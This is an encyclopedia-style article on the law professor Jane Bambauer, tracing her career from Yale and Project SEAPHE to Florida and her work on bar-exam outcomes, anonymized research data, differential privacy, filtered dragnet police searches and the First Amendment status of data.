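# Jane Bambauer: career and work on privacy, data, speech and tort law

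## Education and career, from Yale to Florida

Jane Bambauer is an American legal scholar who studies what the law should let people, companies and governments do with information. The University of Florida Levin College of Law's *Jane Bambauer* lists her current titles as Professor of Law, Brechner Eminent Scholar in the university's College of Journalism and Communications, and Associate Dean for Strategy and Innovation. She researches the social harms and benefits of large data sets, predictive algorithms and artificial intelligence, and is often skeptical of laws that restrict information. She teaches torts, the First Amendment, media law, criminal procedure and privacy law, and most of her articles are in these fields.

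A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages. The most familiar is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist may have to compensate the cyclist, whether or not the state also prosecutes. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government restrictions on speech and the press. It binds only the government, so a private website that deletes a post does not violate it, but a state law ordering the deletion might. A court also uses government power when it awards damages for something a person said, so tort law and free speech law sometimes conflict. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Many disputes under it concern what police may look at and whether they first need a warrant from a judge.

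American law professors publish mostly in law reviews, journals that law schools sponsor and students usually edit. The articles are long and often end with a proposal for judges or legislators. An endowed chair is a professorship that a donor's gift pays for, generally out of investment income, and is usually named after the donor.

### Yale and Project SEAPHE

According to *Jane Bambauer*, an entry in the legal directory Justia, Bambauer earned a B.S. in mathematics with distinction from Yale in 2002 and won an undergraduate mathematics prize each year from 2000 to 2002, including the Stanley prize. She earned her law degree from Yale Law School in 2006. As a law student, she worked on landlord and tenant cases at a legal aid office in New Haven and edited for the *Journal of Law and Feminism*.

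She then directed Project SEAPHE (Scale and Effects of Admissions Preferences in Higher Education) at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Justia gives no dates for the post, but she held it in August 2010, when she published *Marooned* (Yakowitz, 2010), her first study of law graduates. She published her early work as Jane Yakowitz and, from 2012, published as Jane Bambauer.

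The project grew out of an argument about affirmative action. In 2004 the UCLA law professor Richard Sander, whom Bambauer thanked in *Marooned* for his mentorship, published an article that Vikram Amar (2007) called "very controversial" in a FindLaw column on the dispute. Sander argued that students who enter a law school with test scores and college grades far below those of their classmates learn less, earn lower grades and fail the bar exam (the licensing test for lawyers) more often than they would at a less selective school. If this "mismatch" effect is large enough, racial preferences in admissions could reduce the number of black lawyers. Sander estimated that ending the preferences would raise that number by 7.9 percent. In a 2005 reply, Ian Ayres and Richard Brooks estimated that it would instead fall by about 12.7 percent.

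Better data might have narrowed that gap. A proper test of mismatch needs individual student records that link race, admission scores, law school, grades and bar results, and law schools and state bars held most of those records. In 2006 Sander asked the State Bar of California for its files with personal identities removed. The bar refused, citing privacy. Sander and the First Amendment Coalition, a group that campaigns for open government, sued in 2008, but a California appeals court held in 2018 that the bar had no duty to release the records. Elsewhere, Sander and Robert Steinbuch, a law professor at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, obtained the public release of data on about 6,500 students at four law schools, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Law School "Mismatch" Data from UCLA Lawprof Richard Sander*. Project SEAPHE posted on its website the statistical reports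 that the California bar had commissioned over the years.

Bambauer began her career at a project whose central question depended on data that an institution was withholding on privacy grounds. In 2011 she published *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, which defends releasing anonymized research data. The two are plausibly connected, though the article's argument does not depend on the California dispute.

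### What happens to graduates who fail the bar

*Marooned* examined how much failing the bar harmed law students, which nobody had measured. In the mismatch debate, Sander's critics and supporters had argued over how many students would fail under different admissions policies. Bambauer looked for graduates who had taken a bar exam but never passed one, whom she called never-passers.

No data set both identified law graduates who had failed the bar exam and followed their careers. Bambauer's main source was a 1993 Census Bureau survey of more than 130,000 college graduates, of whom 3,080 had law degrees. The survey asked about licences but not about bar exams, so she had to infer failure. She counted unlicensed law graduates who gave their job as "lawyer/judge", who worked outside law because they could find nothing suitable in it, or who worked part time because they could not find a full-time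 job. She added unemployed law graduates who said no suitable work was available, and removed anyone with an MBA or a doctorate. That left 308 people. For the first months after graduation, she used a separate study that tracked more than 24,000 students who entered law school in 1991, and her staff held 90-minute interviews with nearly 200 recent graduates who had failed at least once.

She put the number of never-passers in the United States at about 150,000, roughly one law graduate in ten. This is the midpoint of two rough estimates, 165,000 based on the number of people with law degrees and 135,000 based on the number of college graduates. In the Census data, 17.1 percent of Black graduates were never-passers, compared with 8.1 percent of white graduates. But race had no statistically significant effect on passing once Bambauer controlled for admission test scores and grades.

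The median salaries show a poor start followed by a partial recovery:

| Age | College graduates | Never-passers | Lawyers | Lawyers at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | $35,600 | $32,000 | $48,000 | $35,000 |
| 30–39 | $42,000 | $48,000 | $64,000 | $48,000 |
| 40–49 | $46,250 | $54,000 | $83,600 | $56,350 |
| 50–59 | $48,416 | $62,849 | $86,400 | $60,000 |

Never-passers under 30 earned less than the typical college graduate, although their college grades had been slightly better than average. They overtook college graduates in their thirties but never earned as much as the median lawyer. Bambauer thought the last column was the fairer comparison, because never-passers would more likely have become low-earning lawyers than average ones if they had barely passed the exam. By that standard, they had caught up by their thirties. She concluded that law school left these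 graduates financially worse off for about the first half of their careers, and that schools should give weak applicants candid figures on the risk.

Some of this hardship came before the exam. Before finishing law school, only 19.6 percent of future never-passers had a job lined up, compared with 33 percent of those who would go on to pass, and no exam result could yet have affected either figure. Bambauer herself warned that traits such as low motivation could explain both the failure and the weak career. Her method of finding never-passers must also exaggerate the early hardship to some degree, because three of her four criteria pick out people who were unemployed, underemployed or unable to find suitable legal work. A graduate who failed the bar and went happily into business at 27 would probably not appear in the group. The recovery is uncertain too, since the table compares people of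 different ages in one survey and does not follow the same people over time. Bambauer described the data as fit only for "a rough sketch", which seems right, though the finding that early costs exceed later ones is more secure than any single dollar figure.

Her second study of the profession, *The Secret of My Success* (Sander and Bambauer, 2012), used several large data sets to compare the effects of social class, law school prestige and law school grades on lawyers' success, measured by earnings and by whether associates at big firms became partners. In a draft quoted in UC Davis School of Law's *Elitism and Education (Part I)*, Sander and Bambauer reported that grades were "the most important predictor of career success" and mattered decisively more than the "eliteness" of the school. They found that class strongly affected who reached law school but had little or no visible effect on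 careers afterwards. The published version, in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, kept the same broad conclusion. According to the summary in CM Law Library Blog's *Legal Career Success* (2012), it held that class and prestige had once been crucial but were no longer necessarily decisive.

The result also matters for the mismatch debate. If grades count for more than prestige, a student who would finish near the bottom of a famous school might do better near the top of a less famous one, contrary to the conventional advice to attend the most prestigious school that offers admission. Sander had argued something close to this in 2004. But high grades may partly reflect ability or drive that employers would have rewarded anyway, and a student cannot acquire those by changing schools.

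### Brooklyn and Arizona

By April 2011 Bambauer was a visiting assistant professor at Brooklyn Law School, according to *Jane Yakowitz on Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), Technology Liberation Front's notice for a podcast interview about that article. Visiting posts are temporary and often a step towards a permanent job.

Bambauer took a permanent job at the University of Arizona's James E. Rogers College of Law. Justia lists her as an associate professor there from 2012 to 2017. She then became a full professor, and University of Arizona Law's *For the Record* (2021) gives her title as Professor of Law in May 2021. The International Center for Law and Economics biography, *Jane Bambauer*, describes her as a former associate professor at Arizona, omitting her later promotion. Justia is out of date in still listing her Arizona professorship as current alongside the Florida one.

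Most of the work other scholars know her for dates from her Arizona years. She published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2014, the *Michigan Law Review* in 2015 and the *California Law Review* in 2017, on subjects ranging from the constitutional status of data to police searches. She also co-wrote the second edition of a law school casebook, *Dobbs Advanced Torts* (2022), with Ellen Bublick and a third author, Arellano. It covers torts that injure people's finances or dignity rather than their bodies. She remained interested in statistics. A biography from her Arizona years, Silicon Flatirons' *Jane Bambauer*, mentions data-driven research on biased judgment, legal education and legal careers.

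In May 2021 Bambauer became an executive editor of the new *Journal of Free Speech Law*, which is edited by professors rather than students. Its first issue, published that July, was about regulating social media companies' decisions to remove posts. The same month, University of Arizona Law (2021) named her Distinguished Legal Scholar in the first round of its faculty research awards.

She also helped to run the Center for Quantum Networks, a multi-institution engineering research centre funded by the National Science Foundation. Quantum networks would link devices by sending quantum states between them, with possible uses in secure communication and computing. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Jane Bambauer* describes her as co-deputy director, responsible for supporting research on economic and regulatory policy for new quantum markets. Florida's biographies call her deputy director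 and describe the post as a past position. None of these biographies gives dates for it.

### The Brechner chair at Florida

In May 2023 the University of Florida's College of Journalism and Communications and Levin College of Law jointly announced Bambauer's appointment. She became the Brechner Eminent Scholar in Mass Communication at the journalism college, a professor of law at the law college, and head of the Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project.

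Clay Calvert, a media law scholar who held the chair and directed the same project before Bambauer, also had an appointment across the two colleges. When the law school made him a joint professor, he was to teach one media law course at each college every year, according to the University of Florida Levin College of Law's *Clay Calvert Jointly Appointed as a Professor of Law*. Calvert held both posts until January 2023 and is now professor emeritus, according to ExpertFile's *Clay Calvert*.

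In February 2023 the journalism college announced a new Brechner Center for the Advancement of the First Amendment, combining the First Amendment Project with a sister project on freedom of information, the public's right to obtain government records. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project (2023) named David Cuillier, a journalism professor at Arizona, as its director. Both halves of the new center therefore recruited their directors from the same university within a few months.

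The Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project describes itself as non-profit and non-partisan. Its staff file briefs in court cases, testify before legislatures on bills that affect speech, write for law journals and newspapers, and comment for the news media. They have worked on topics including the regulation of social media, the speech rights of public school students, broadcast indecency, and the laws that let journalists protect their sources. The project is named after its main benefactor, who died in 2011.

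Bambauer's titles at Florida vary by source. In September 2023, the journalism college's *Jane Bambauer Comments on Disney's Countersuit Against Alleged Breach of Contract* called her Brechner Eminent Scholar "in Free Speech Law", although the appointment notice had given the chair's field as mass communication. The college's profile, *Jane Bambauer, J.D.*, lists her as the current chair of a federal advisory subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, while the law school's more recent profile lists that as a past role. *Jane Bambauer*, an undated entry in the University of Florida's guide to experts, lists her as director of the First Amendment Project.

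The start date of her associate deanship is less clear than those of her other Florida posts. The law school lists the post without a starting year, and the journalism college's profile omits it, which suggests it began after 2023. The university's research record, also titled *Jane Bambauer*, places her in the law dean's office. It also lists a Democracy Fund grant, running from April 2024 to June 2026, for work on nuisance public records requests and how governments can limit their harm while preserving public access.

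## Privacy, research data and police searches

In her work on privacy, Bambauer weighs the harm that a use of data might cause against the harm of forbidding that use. She did this first for research data, and later for police searches and consumer privacy law. In each field, she argues that other scholars give too little weight to the harm of forbidding the use.

### Research data as a commons

In *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, Bambauer (2011) described research data as a commons, or shared resource, that shrinks when people withdraw their records. A common pasture is usually said to fail through overuse, because each herder gains by adding one more animal, whereas using data does not deplete them. Each person who withdraws a record avoids a small risk and loses almost nothing, since no study depends on one record. If many people withdraw, everyone loses the research, and the remaining records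 may no longer represent the population.

The small risk is re-identification, which means working out who a record describes after someone has removed the names and other identifiers. In the best-known case, from the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data without names by matching his date of birth, sex and ZIP code to a public list of voters.

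The law professor Paul Ohm built on such cases in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the main article on the other side of the debate. Ohm argued that almost any detail in a record can link it to outside information, that the amount of outside information keeps growing, and that each successful match makes the next one easier. He wrote that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." He wanted legislators to stop exempting data from privacy law merely because someone had deleted the names.

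Bambauer replied that legal scholars had misread the computer science and that attacks possible in theory rarely happen. She relied on a test run for the US Department of Health and Human Services. A team took about 15,000 patient records, stripped of identifiers to the standard set by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It tried to match them to a commercial database of named people and correctly identified two patients, or 0.013 percent.

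That figure is low, but it comes from one team using one outside source on carefully stripped records. HIPAA's standard method cuts dates to the year and ZIP codes to their first three digits at most, which blurs the details that had exposed Weld. Richer data give an attacker more details to match. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They calculated that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates could single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They also tried the method on 50 public profiles from a film website and found two apparent matches. Ohm stressed the 99 percent figure, which shows how exposed the records were. Bambauer cared more about how often anyone carries out such an attack and does harm with it. Her evidence on that question is weaker than it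 looks, because a malicious attacker has no reason to announce a success.

Under her proposed rule, a publisher of data would be immune from privacy claims if it removed direct identifiers and took one further precaution. It could either check that common traits such as race, sex and location did not pick out very small groups, or release only a random sample, so that someone trying to identify a person could not be sure that person was in the data. The rule would also make it a crime to re-identify a person and reveal the result.

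Later research has weakened the case for sampling. In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye built a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct even when the data cover only a fraction of the population. They estimated that an attacker could use 15 demographic attributes to correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any data set. The attacker must already know those attributes, so the figure measures how distinctive people are and does not predict how many would be attacked.

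Such attacks have since become easier with language models. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used these models to link pseudonymous online accounts by what their owners had written. At best, they found 68 percent of the true links, with 90 percent of their matches correct, while the best older method found almost none. The experiment used free text, whereas Bambauer was mainly defending tables of survey, school and medical data. But she argued that attacks were rare partly because they took skill and time, and they now take less of both.

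### Differential privacy and "Fool's Gold"

Computer scientists had meanwhile developed differential privacy, which replaces guesses about attackers with a mathematical limit. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and a randomized procedure M that publishes a result. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

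The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, so an observer learns little about that person from the result. The simplest way to meet this limit is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one person's data could change the true answer.

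In *Fool's Gold* (2014), Bambauer, Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Rathindra Sarathy argued that this formula ruins most research. Counts remain usable, but other statistics can come out absurd, such as an average income in the negative millions or a correlation above 1. A hypothetical town of 1,000 adults shows why. Eighty of them have diabetes, their average income is $50,000, and nobody earns more than $200,000.

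| Published statistic | Sensitivity | Noise scale at ε = 0.5 | Range of 95% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with diabetes | 1 | 2 | 74 to 86 |
| Average income, allowing for incomes up to $1 billion | $1 million | $2 million | −$5.9 million to $6.0 million |
| Average income, with each income capped at $200,000 | $200 | $400 | $48,800 to $51,200 |

One person can change the count by at most 1, but can change the average income by far more. The guarantee must hold for anyone who might be in the data. If a billionaire could live in the town, replacing one resident could move the average by $1 million, and the noise must be large enough to hide that. The published average would then be negative almost half the time, even though no billionaire lives there.

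One solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to cap incomes before averaging them, as long as the statistician sets the cap without looking at the private data. Capping understates the average in a town with very high earners, but it cuts the noise by a factor of 5,000. The statistician could also publish the median instead, using the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It picks randomly among candidate answers but is much more likely to pick those closest to the truth. A billionaire shifts the median no more than any other high earner does, so the result can be fairly accurate.

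Defenders of differential privacy therefore thought the article blamed the definition for the faults of one crude way of meeting it. *An exercise in careful misreading* (2014), a post on the engineer Anand Sarwate's blog, called the article "relentlessly negative" and said it relied on "a single mechanism: output perturbation," which adds noise to the finished answer. That criticism seems right, because the income example shows that a careless use of the method fails but cannot support the article's claim that differential privacy will "usually" give either very wrong results or useless protection.

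The complaint about useless protection has held up better. Organizations can always get accurate results by choosing a large ε, and some do. For the 2020 census redistricting data, the Census Bureau used a slightly looser version of the guarantee with an ε of about 19.6. At that value e^ε is more than 300 million, so the formula alone guarantees very little. Josep Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues raised similar doubts in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, which warned that the method is "not a silver bullet." *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) defends the method by arguing that ε is hard to interpret because privacy risk is hard to estimate, and that rival methods face the same difficulty but don't express the risk as a number. ε is also a worst-case limit, so the real risk may be much lower even when ε is large. But an organization that relies on that point needs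 evidence about likely attacks, which is the kind of evidence Bambauer wanted in 2011.

### Property or tort

The safe harbor in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* would let publishers release data without asking for consent. In *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, Bambauer (2024) extended this approach to privacy law in general. She contrasts two models that differ in who decides whether a use of data is wrong. In a property model, the person described by the data decides, and everyone else needs permission. She considers the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) an example of this model. In a tort model, a judge, legislature or regulator decides after weighing benefits and risks. People may collect and use information about each other unless they foreseeably cause unjustified harm.

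Bambauer argues that property rights work well when owners know the best use of what they own and can bargain easily. Personal data meet neither condition. People tell researchers that they value privacy but give it up for small rewards, and most don't have time to judge every request for consent. Refusing consent can also harm others. In 2023 Italian regulators blocked ChatGPT because its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting users' queries, yet AI companies need to monitor use to catch dangerous misuse. She proposes that lawmakers list some practices that always violate privacy and others that are always lawful, and set benchmarks for judging new practices.

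Jim Harper, a legal scholar, defends the property model in AEI's *Privacy and Property Smackdown*. He argues that the terms people accept from online services are already contracts that allocate property rights in personal information. In *Privacy as Property?*, Solove rejects property rights for a different reason. He argues that owners can sign them away and that companies are powerful enough to make them do so.

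Daniel Solove and Bambauer both reject property rights in personal data, but they disagree about what counts as harm. Solove and Danielle Citron argued in 2018 that anxiety after a data breach should count. Bambauer answers that a company liable for anxiety, or for the chance of a wrong prediction, would have to seek consent for almost everything, as it does under the GDPR. But under her narrower definition, which covers only concrete, traceable losses, many victims of identity theft would get no compensation because they could not prove which company leaked their data.

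### Counting searches of innocent people

Police also use data that companies hold. Under the third-party doctrine, the government can collect many such records without triggering the Fourth Amendment, on the theory that customers gave up their privacy when they shared the information. Bambauer (2015), in *Other People's Papers*, agreed that the doctrine needed reform but thought the leading proposals would restrict too much. Because computers can filter data, the law could give police more of the relevant information and less of everything else. Blocking access would also keep police from getting records that can clear the wrongly accused.

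In *Hassle*, Bambauer (2015) offered a way to measure the burden of a search. Courts usually ask how strong the evidence against a suspect is and whether it is individual to that suspect. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates individual evidence with *Terry v. Ohio*, in which an officer watched two men walk past a storefront repeatedly before stopping them. Bambauer argued that the one real benefit of requiring individual evidence is that it limits "hassle," the chance that an innocent person will experience a search or seizure.

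Searches based on strong suspicion can still cause a lot of hassle for innocent people. In a city of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom possess illegal drugs, one search method might lead police to 200 people and another to 20,000, with half the people searched under each method having drugs. The level of suspicion is identical, but police would search 100 of the 90,000 innocent residents under the first method, or about 0.1 percent, and 10,000 under the second, or 11 percent. A court that looked only at the evidence against one defendant would miss the difference.

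### How a filtered dragnet works

In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, Bambauer (2024) combined these ideas in what she calls a filtered dragnet, a digital search that starts from the details of a crime and shows police only likely matches. For example, if police know that a murderer visited the scene the day before the killing, they can give a phone company the place and both times. The company's computers then check every customer's location records without showing them to anyone. The system reveals a customer's identity and relevant records to police only if the combined details make it highly probable that the customer committed the crime, and it withholds everything else.

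This design depends mainly on the probability threshold. Being the only match is not enough, because a neighbor or a shop assistant might also have been there on both days. Bambauer concedes that most current searches do not meet her definition. For example, police searching for relatives of an unknown DNA donor learn the names of people who cannot have committed the crime.

She prefers this approach to investigations that begin with a suspect because police cannot choose whom the search will identify. If it points to someone rich or well connected, police will find the result harder to ignore. It may also spare witnesses from retaliation and suspects from rough physical searches, and it could solve more crimes. She cites figures showing that police clear 42 percent of reported violent crimes and under 15 percent of property crimes, and research finding that the likelihood of being caught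 deters crime better than long sentences do.

Her main example is a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google released the data in three steps, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). It first gave police anonymized locations for phones within 150 meters of the bank, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after. Police narrowed the list, and Google gave them two hours of data on the remaining phones, including movements outside the area. Police then narrowed the list again, and Google supplied names.

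The first step of the geofence search turned up 19 phones. Bambauer writes that the data cleared all 18 bystanders without revealing their names to police. She contrasts them with two men the FBI had investigated by ordinary methods, one because of a false tip and the other because he owned a similar car. But according to the Court's summary, Google identified the robber, Okello Chatrie, and two other users, who therefore lost their anonymity. The comparison may still favor the geofence, but by less than she suggests.

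### The danger of catching everyone

Bambauer thinks the real threat from filtered dragnets is tyranny. American criminal codes forbid much minor conduct, sentences are long, and police and prosecutors choose which cases to pursue. Low detection rates protect people from the full force of this system. If police could detect almost every offense, officials could threaten almost anyone with prison. The Supreme Court currently offers little protection. In *Atwater v. Lago Vista* (2001), it upheld the arrest of a mother for a seatbelt violation.

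She therefore asks courts both to allow filtered dragnets and to restrict criminal law. An arrest would be constitutional only for seriously blameworthy conduct, and punishment would have to be proportionate. One sign that conduct deserves criminal punishment is that few people engage in it. Police would have to use these dragnets evenly, so a department that investigated robberies near wealthy schools could not ignore similar ones near poor schools. They would also have to search the largest suitable database. DNA searches limited to people police have already arrested would be suspect, because arrest rates differ across racial groups.

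She argues that legislatures will not cut punishments and expand detection together. If they cut punishments first, crime will rise and voters will object, and if they expand detection first, people will have good reason to fear it. She calls her plan "almost embarrassingly" ambitious and admits that the Fourth Amendment is not the obvious basis for limits on sentencing. Police are already adopting these detection tools, but no court has accepted the restrictions she wants in exchange.

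### The critics and the Supreme Court

Critics of geofence searches reject her view that privacy is a minor concern. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the Supreme Court on behalf of 14 scholars that police need "particularized probable cause." The Virginia police had no reason to suspect most of the people whose data they obtained. Ferguson (2024) calls an overbroad demand for data "digital rummaging" and considers it a constitutional harm in itself. According to the Knight Institute's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), such searches also threaten journalists' ability to gather confidential information. A perfect filtered dragnet would keep an innocent journalist's meeting with a source hidden from police, but the source would have to trust a filter that outsiders cannot see.

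On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police had searched Chatrie when they acquired his location data. The majority refused to exempt short periods of location data and rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing data with Google. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). The ruling may still allow filtered dragnets, since Bambauer expects them to easily meet the requirements for a warrant. It fits less well with her claim that they pose almost no threat to Fourth Amendment privacy, because the majority held that the amount of information police obtain does not matter.

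A harder problem for her is whether scanning a database counts as a search of everyone in it. Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2025) that courts were divided on how much of a search such a scan is. In 2021 a federal appeals court blocked a Baltimore program that recorded the city from the air, although police could view the footage only after certain serious crimes. If other courts follow that reasoning, even a perfect filter will not make the search lawful. Geofence warrants have meanwhile lost their main source of data because Google moved users' location histories onto their own phones. According to Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, Google told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer such requests from those records.

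Facial recognition raises more doubts about accuracy. Bambauer cites error rates below 10 percent in the field, compared with 20 percent or more for eyewitnesses at lineups, and argues that digital evidence such as phone location will quickly clear people the software misidentifies. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to footage of a shoplifter. Williams had posted a video that supported his alibi, but police did not look for such evidence before arresting him. Bambauer calls for the largest possible database, which could make these mistakes more common. A system that wrongly matches one face in a million will produce about 100 false matches in a search of 100 million portraits, so police would need other evidence to be as certain as she requires.

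Bambauer worked on some of these problems as chair of the law enforcement subcommittee of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the president. In 2024 the subcommittee recommended that federal agencies publish yearly summaries of how they use high-risk tools such as facial recognition. It also called for field tests of police tools and narrower exemptions from the government's public list of AI systems. These proposals are far more modest than her constitutional plan, and agencies could adopt them without a change in search law.

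## Free speech and the regulation of information

Bambauer also objects to broad privacy laws on First Amendment grounds. She argues that a law against collecting or sharing facts restricts speech, so the government must justify it in court. The amount of justification required depends on which test the court applies, and that choice often decides the case. Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis, and almost any sensible reason is enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to most limits on truthful advertising, a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it.

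### When facts count as speech

In *Is Data Speech?*, Bambauer (2014) rejects both the view that information is always speech and the view that it never is. The first view would require a city to have a constitutional reason to repaint a crash barrier streaked with car paint, because the streak records how an accident happened. The second would let Congress order scientists to destroy their climate records.

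The Supreme Court came close to settling whether data are speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies used pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont thought this pushed doctors toward expensive drugs. As Solove describes the law, it restricted pharmacies from disclosing the data for marketing and barred drug companies from using them for marketing without consent. The Court struck the law down 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw a "strong argument" that the data themselves were speech, but he relied on the narrower ground that Vermont had singled out drug marketers and their message while letting others use the same records.

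Courts have been less willing to protect the act of making a record than the use of existing records, which was at issue in *Sorrell*. In *Dietemann v. Time* (1971), two reporters for *Life* magazine had taken a hidden camera and a radio transmitter on a visit to a man who treated illnesses with clay, minerals and gadgets. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected their written account but not the secret recording. Bambauer finds this distinction arbitrary because the reporters were free to describe everything they saw, so the devices did harm only by capturing it more accurately. By the same logic, selling a book would be speech but printing it would not. She prefers *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012), in which another appeals court blocked a state law against recording conversations without everyone's consent, reasoning that a right to publish a recording must include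 a right to make one.

Bambauer proposes her own test, which examines the government's motive and avoids having to define speech. Drawing on Seana Shiffrin, who bases free speech on freedom of thought, she defends a "right to create knowledge." Under her test, a law triggers First Amendment review if it aims to stop people from learning something, or if its practical effect is to hinder learning unreasonably. Privacy laws trigger review because their purpose is to keep someone from knowing something; as she puts it, "Data privacy laws regulate minds, not technology." A ban on theft may keep a thief from reading a stolen book, but its purpose is to protect property.

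This test covers medical privacy rules, wiretap laws, trade secret protection and even laws against hacking. Bambauer accepts this breadth because laws can survive review, and she expects the most important privacy laws to do so. To survive, a law must protect a specific and important interest and restrict no more than that interest requires. One such interest is seclusion, so the man in *Dietemann* might still win because the reporters secretly recorded him at home. Another is confidentiality between doctors and patients, since patients who fear disclosure may not be honest. A general wish for privacy would not be enough. She thought the Obama administration's proposed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was too broad because it would have given people exclusive control of data about themselves.

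Bambauer thinks the Fair Credit Reporting Act has a good purpose but goes beyond what financial confidentiality can justify. In *Phillips v. Grendahl*, a mother who suspected that her daughter's fiancé was lying about his past hired an investigator and learned that he faced claims for unpaid child support. The investigator's report did not list his debts, but it mentioned some of his bank accounts, which made it a consumer report under the Act. The mother was therefore liable for obtaining it.

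Bambauer wants legislators to regulate harmful uses of data and leave most collection alone. The Fair Housing Act works this way, since it forbids landlords from rejecting tenants because of race but cannot stop them from noticing it. Lawmakers could likewise forbid stores from setting prices based on customers' browsing history. They could also require anyone making a recording to give notice.

Her strongest evidence against restricting data collection is the case of the painkiller Vioxx, which was on sale for more than five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. It had caused at least 88,000 heart attacks. One researcher estimated that access to 7 million patient records would have exposed the danger in under three years, and 100 million records in three months. But rules on how data is used are hard to enforce, because a rejected borrower rarely knows which data a lender consulted.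 They also don't prevent theft, while limits on collection reduce the amount of data a company holds that could be stolen or leaked.

### Richards's reply and the courts

Neil Richards, a privacy law scholar, had defended the opposite position before *Sorrell*, arguing in *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment* (2005) that many commercial rules restrict what people say without triggering heightened scrutiny. In 2015 he maintained that *Sorrell* had not changed this. In his view, American courts have rightly left commercial regulation to legislators since the New Deal, and Vermont lost because its law was discriminatory and badly drafted. Most laws on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data would therefore be constitutional.

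Bambauer and Richards disagree about whether privacy law resembles antitrust law. Antitrust law punishes executives for conversations in which they fix prices, and few people think it violates free speech. Richards regards privacy law as the same general kind of commercial regulation. Bambauer answers that antitrust law forbids the agreement and uses the conversation only as evidence, whereas a privacy law often forbids only the transfer of information. Her distinction is sound for a ban on publishing facts, but weaker for a law that enforces a company's promise to keep its customers' data confidential, because such a law resembles contract law.

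Courts have since moved toward Bambauer's position on whether the First Amendment applies, but they have not always reached the result she favors. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), a federal appeals court treated recording as speech and struck down Idaho's ban on filming farm operations without the owner's consent. *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021) concerned a company that had copied billions of photographs from the internet and converted the faces into numerical "faceprints," which let its clients identify strangers. Clearview argued that an Illinois law requiring consent before a company collects such data violated its free speech rights. The trial court applied intermediate scrutiny, upheld the law, and let the case against Clearview proceed. The parties settled in 2022, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

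The *Clearview* ruling supports Bambauer's claim that judges should examine privacy laws under the First Amendment. But the law survived even though it restricts the collection of information, which she considers the wrong stage to regulate. If other courts apply intermediate scrutiny in this way, Richards will be right about most outcomes, even if he is wrong about which test applies.

### The charge of deregulation

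Many scholars think the larger danger is that companies will use free speech law to escape regulation. They often compare recent cases with *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as a violation of freedom of contract. Courts abandoned that approach in the 1930s. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, Kapczynski counts commercial speech law among the developments that "encase private power from democratic revision."

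Jane and Derek Bambauer answered this charge in *Information Libertarianism* (2017). They argue that even a very broad First Amendment leaves the regulatory state intact, because it limits only the regulation of information. The government can still tax, set prices, ban products and punish harmful conduct. Free speech law pushes the government toward these direct methods, which they think have fewer side effects than controlling what people know. They also argue that courts should be suspicious when a government designs censorship to benefit society.

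In *Sorrell*, for example, Vermont could have reduced spending on branded drugs by negotiating lower prices or requiring pharmacists to substitute generics. Instead, it tried to make the companies' sales pitches less persuasive. The Bambauers' argument works well here because the state had other tools, but it is weaker when information is the product. A credit bureau or data broker does little except collect and sell facts, so the government has little else to regulate directly. Such businesses make up a much larger share of the economy now than in the 1930s. Bambauer conceded in 2014 that the First Amendment was blocking some regulations that might improve social welfare. She thought this was a necessary drawback of denying the government power to decide which thoughts are good.

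### A test for false health claims

Bambauer accepts more limits on speech when false information can injure people. *Snake Oil Speech* (Bambauer, 2018) argues that current law protects health claims too little in advertisements and too much elsewhere. Advertisers get no First Amendment protection for false or misleading claims, and regulators often treat weak evidence as proof that a claim is false. But newspapers and websites can publish dangerous false claims almost freely unless they commit fraud or defamation (damaging someone's reputation with a false statement).

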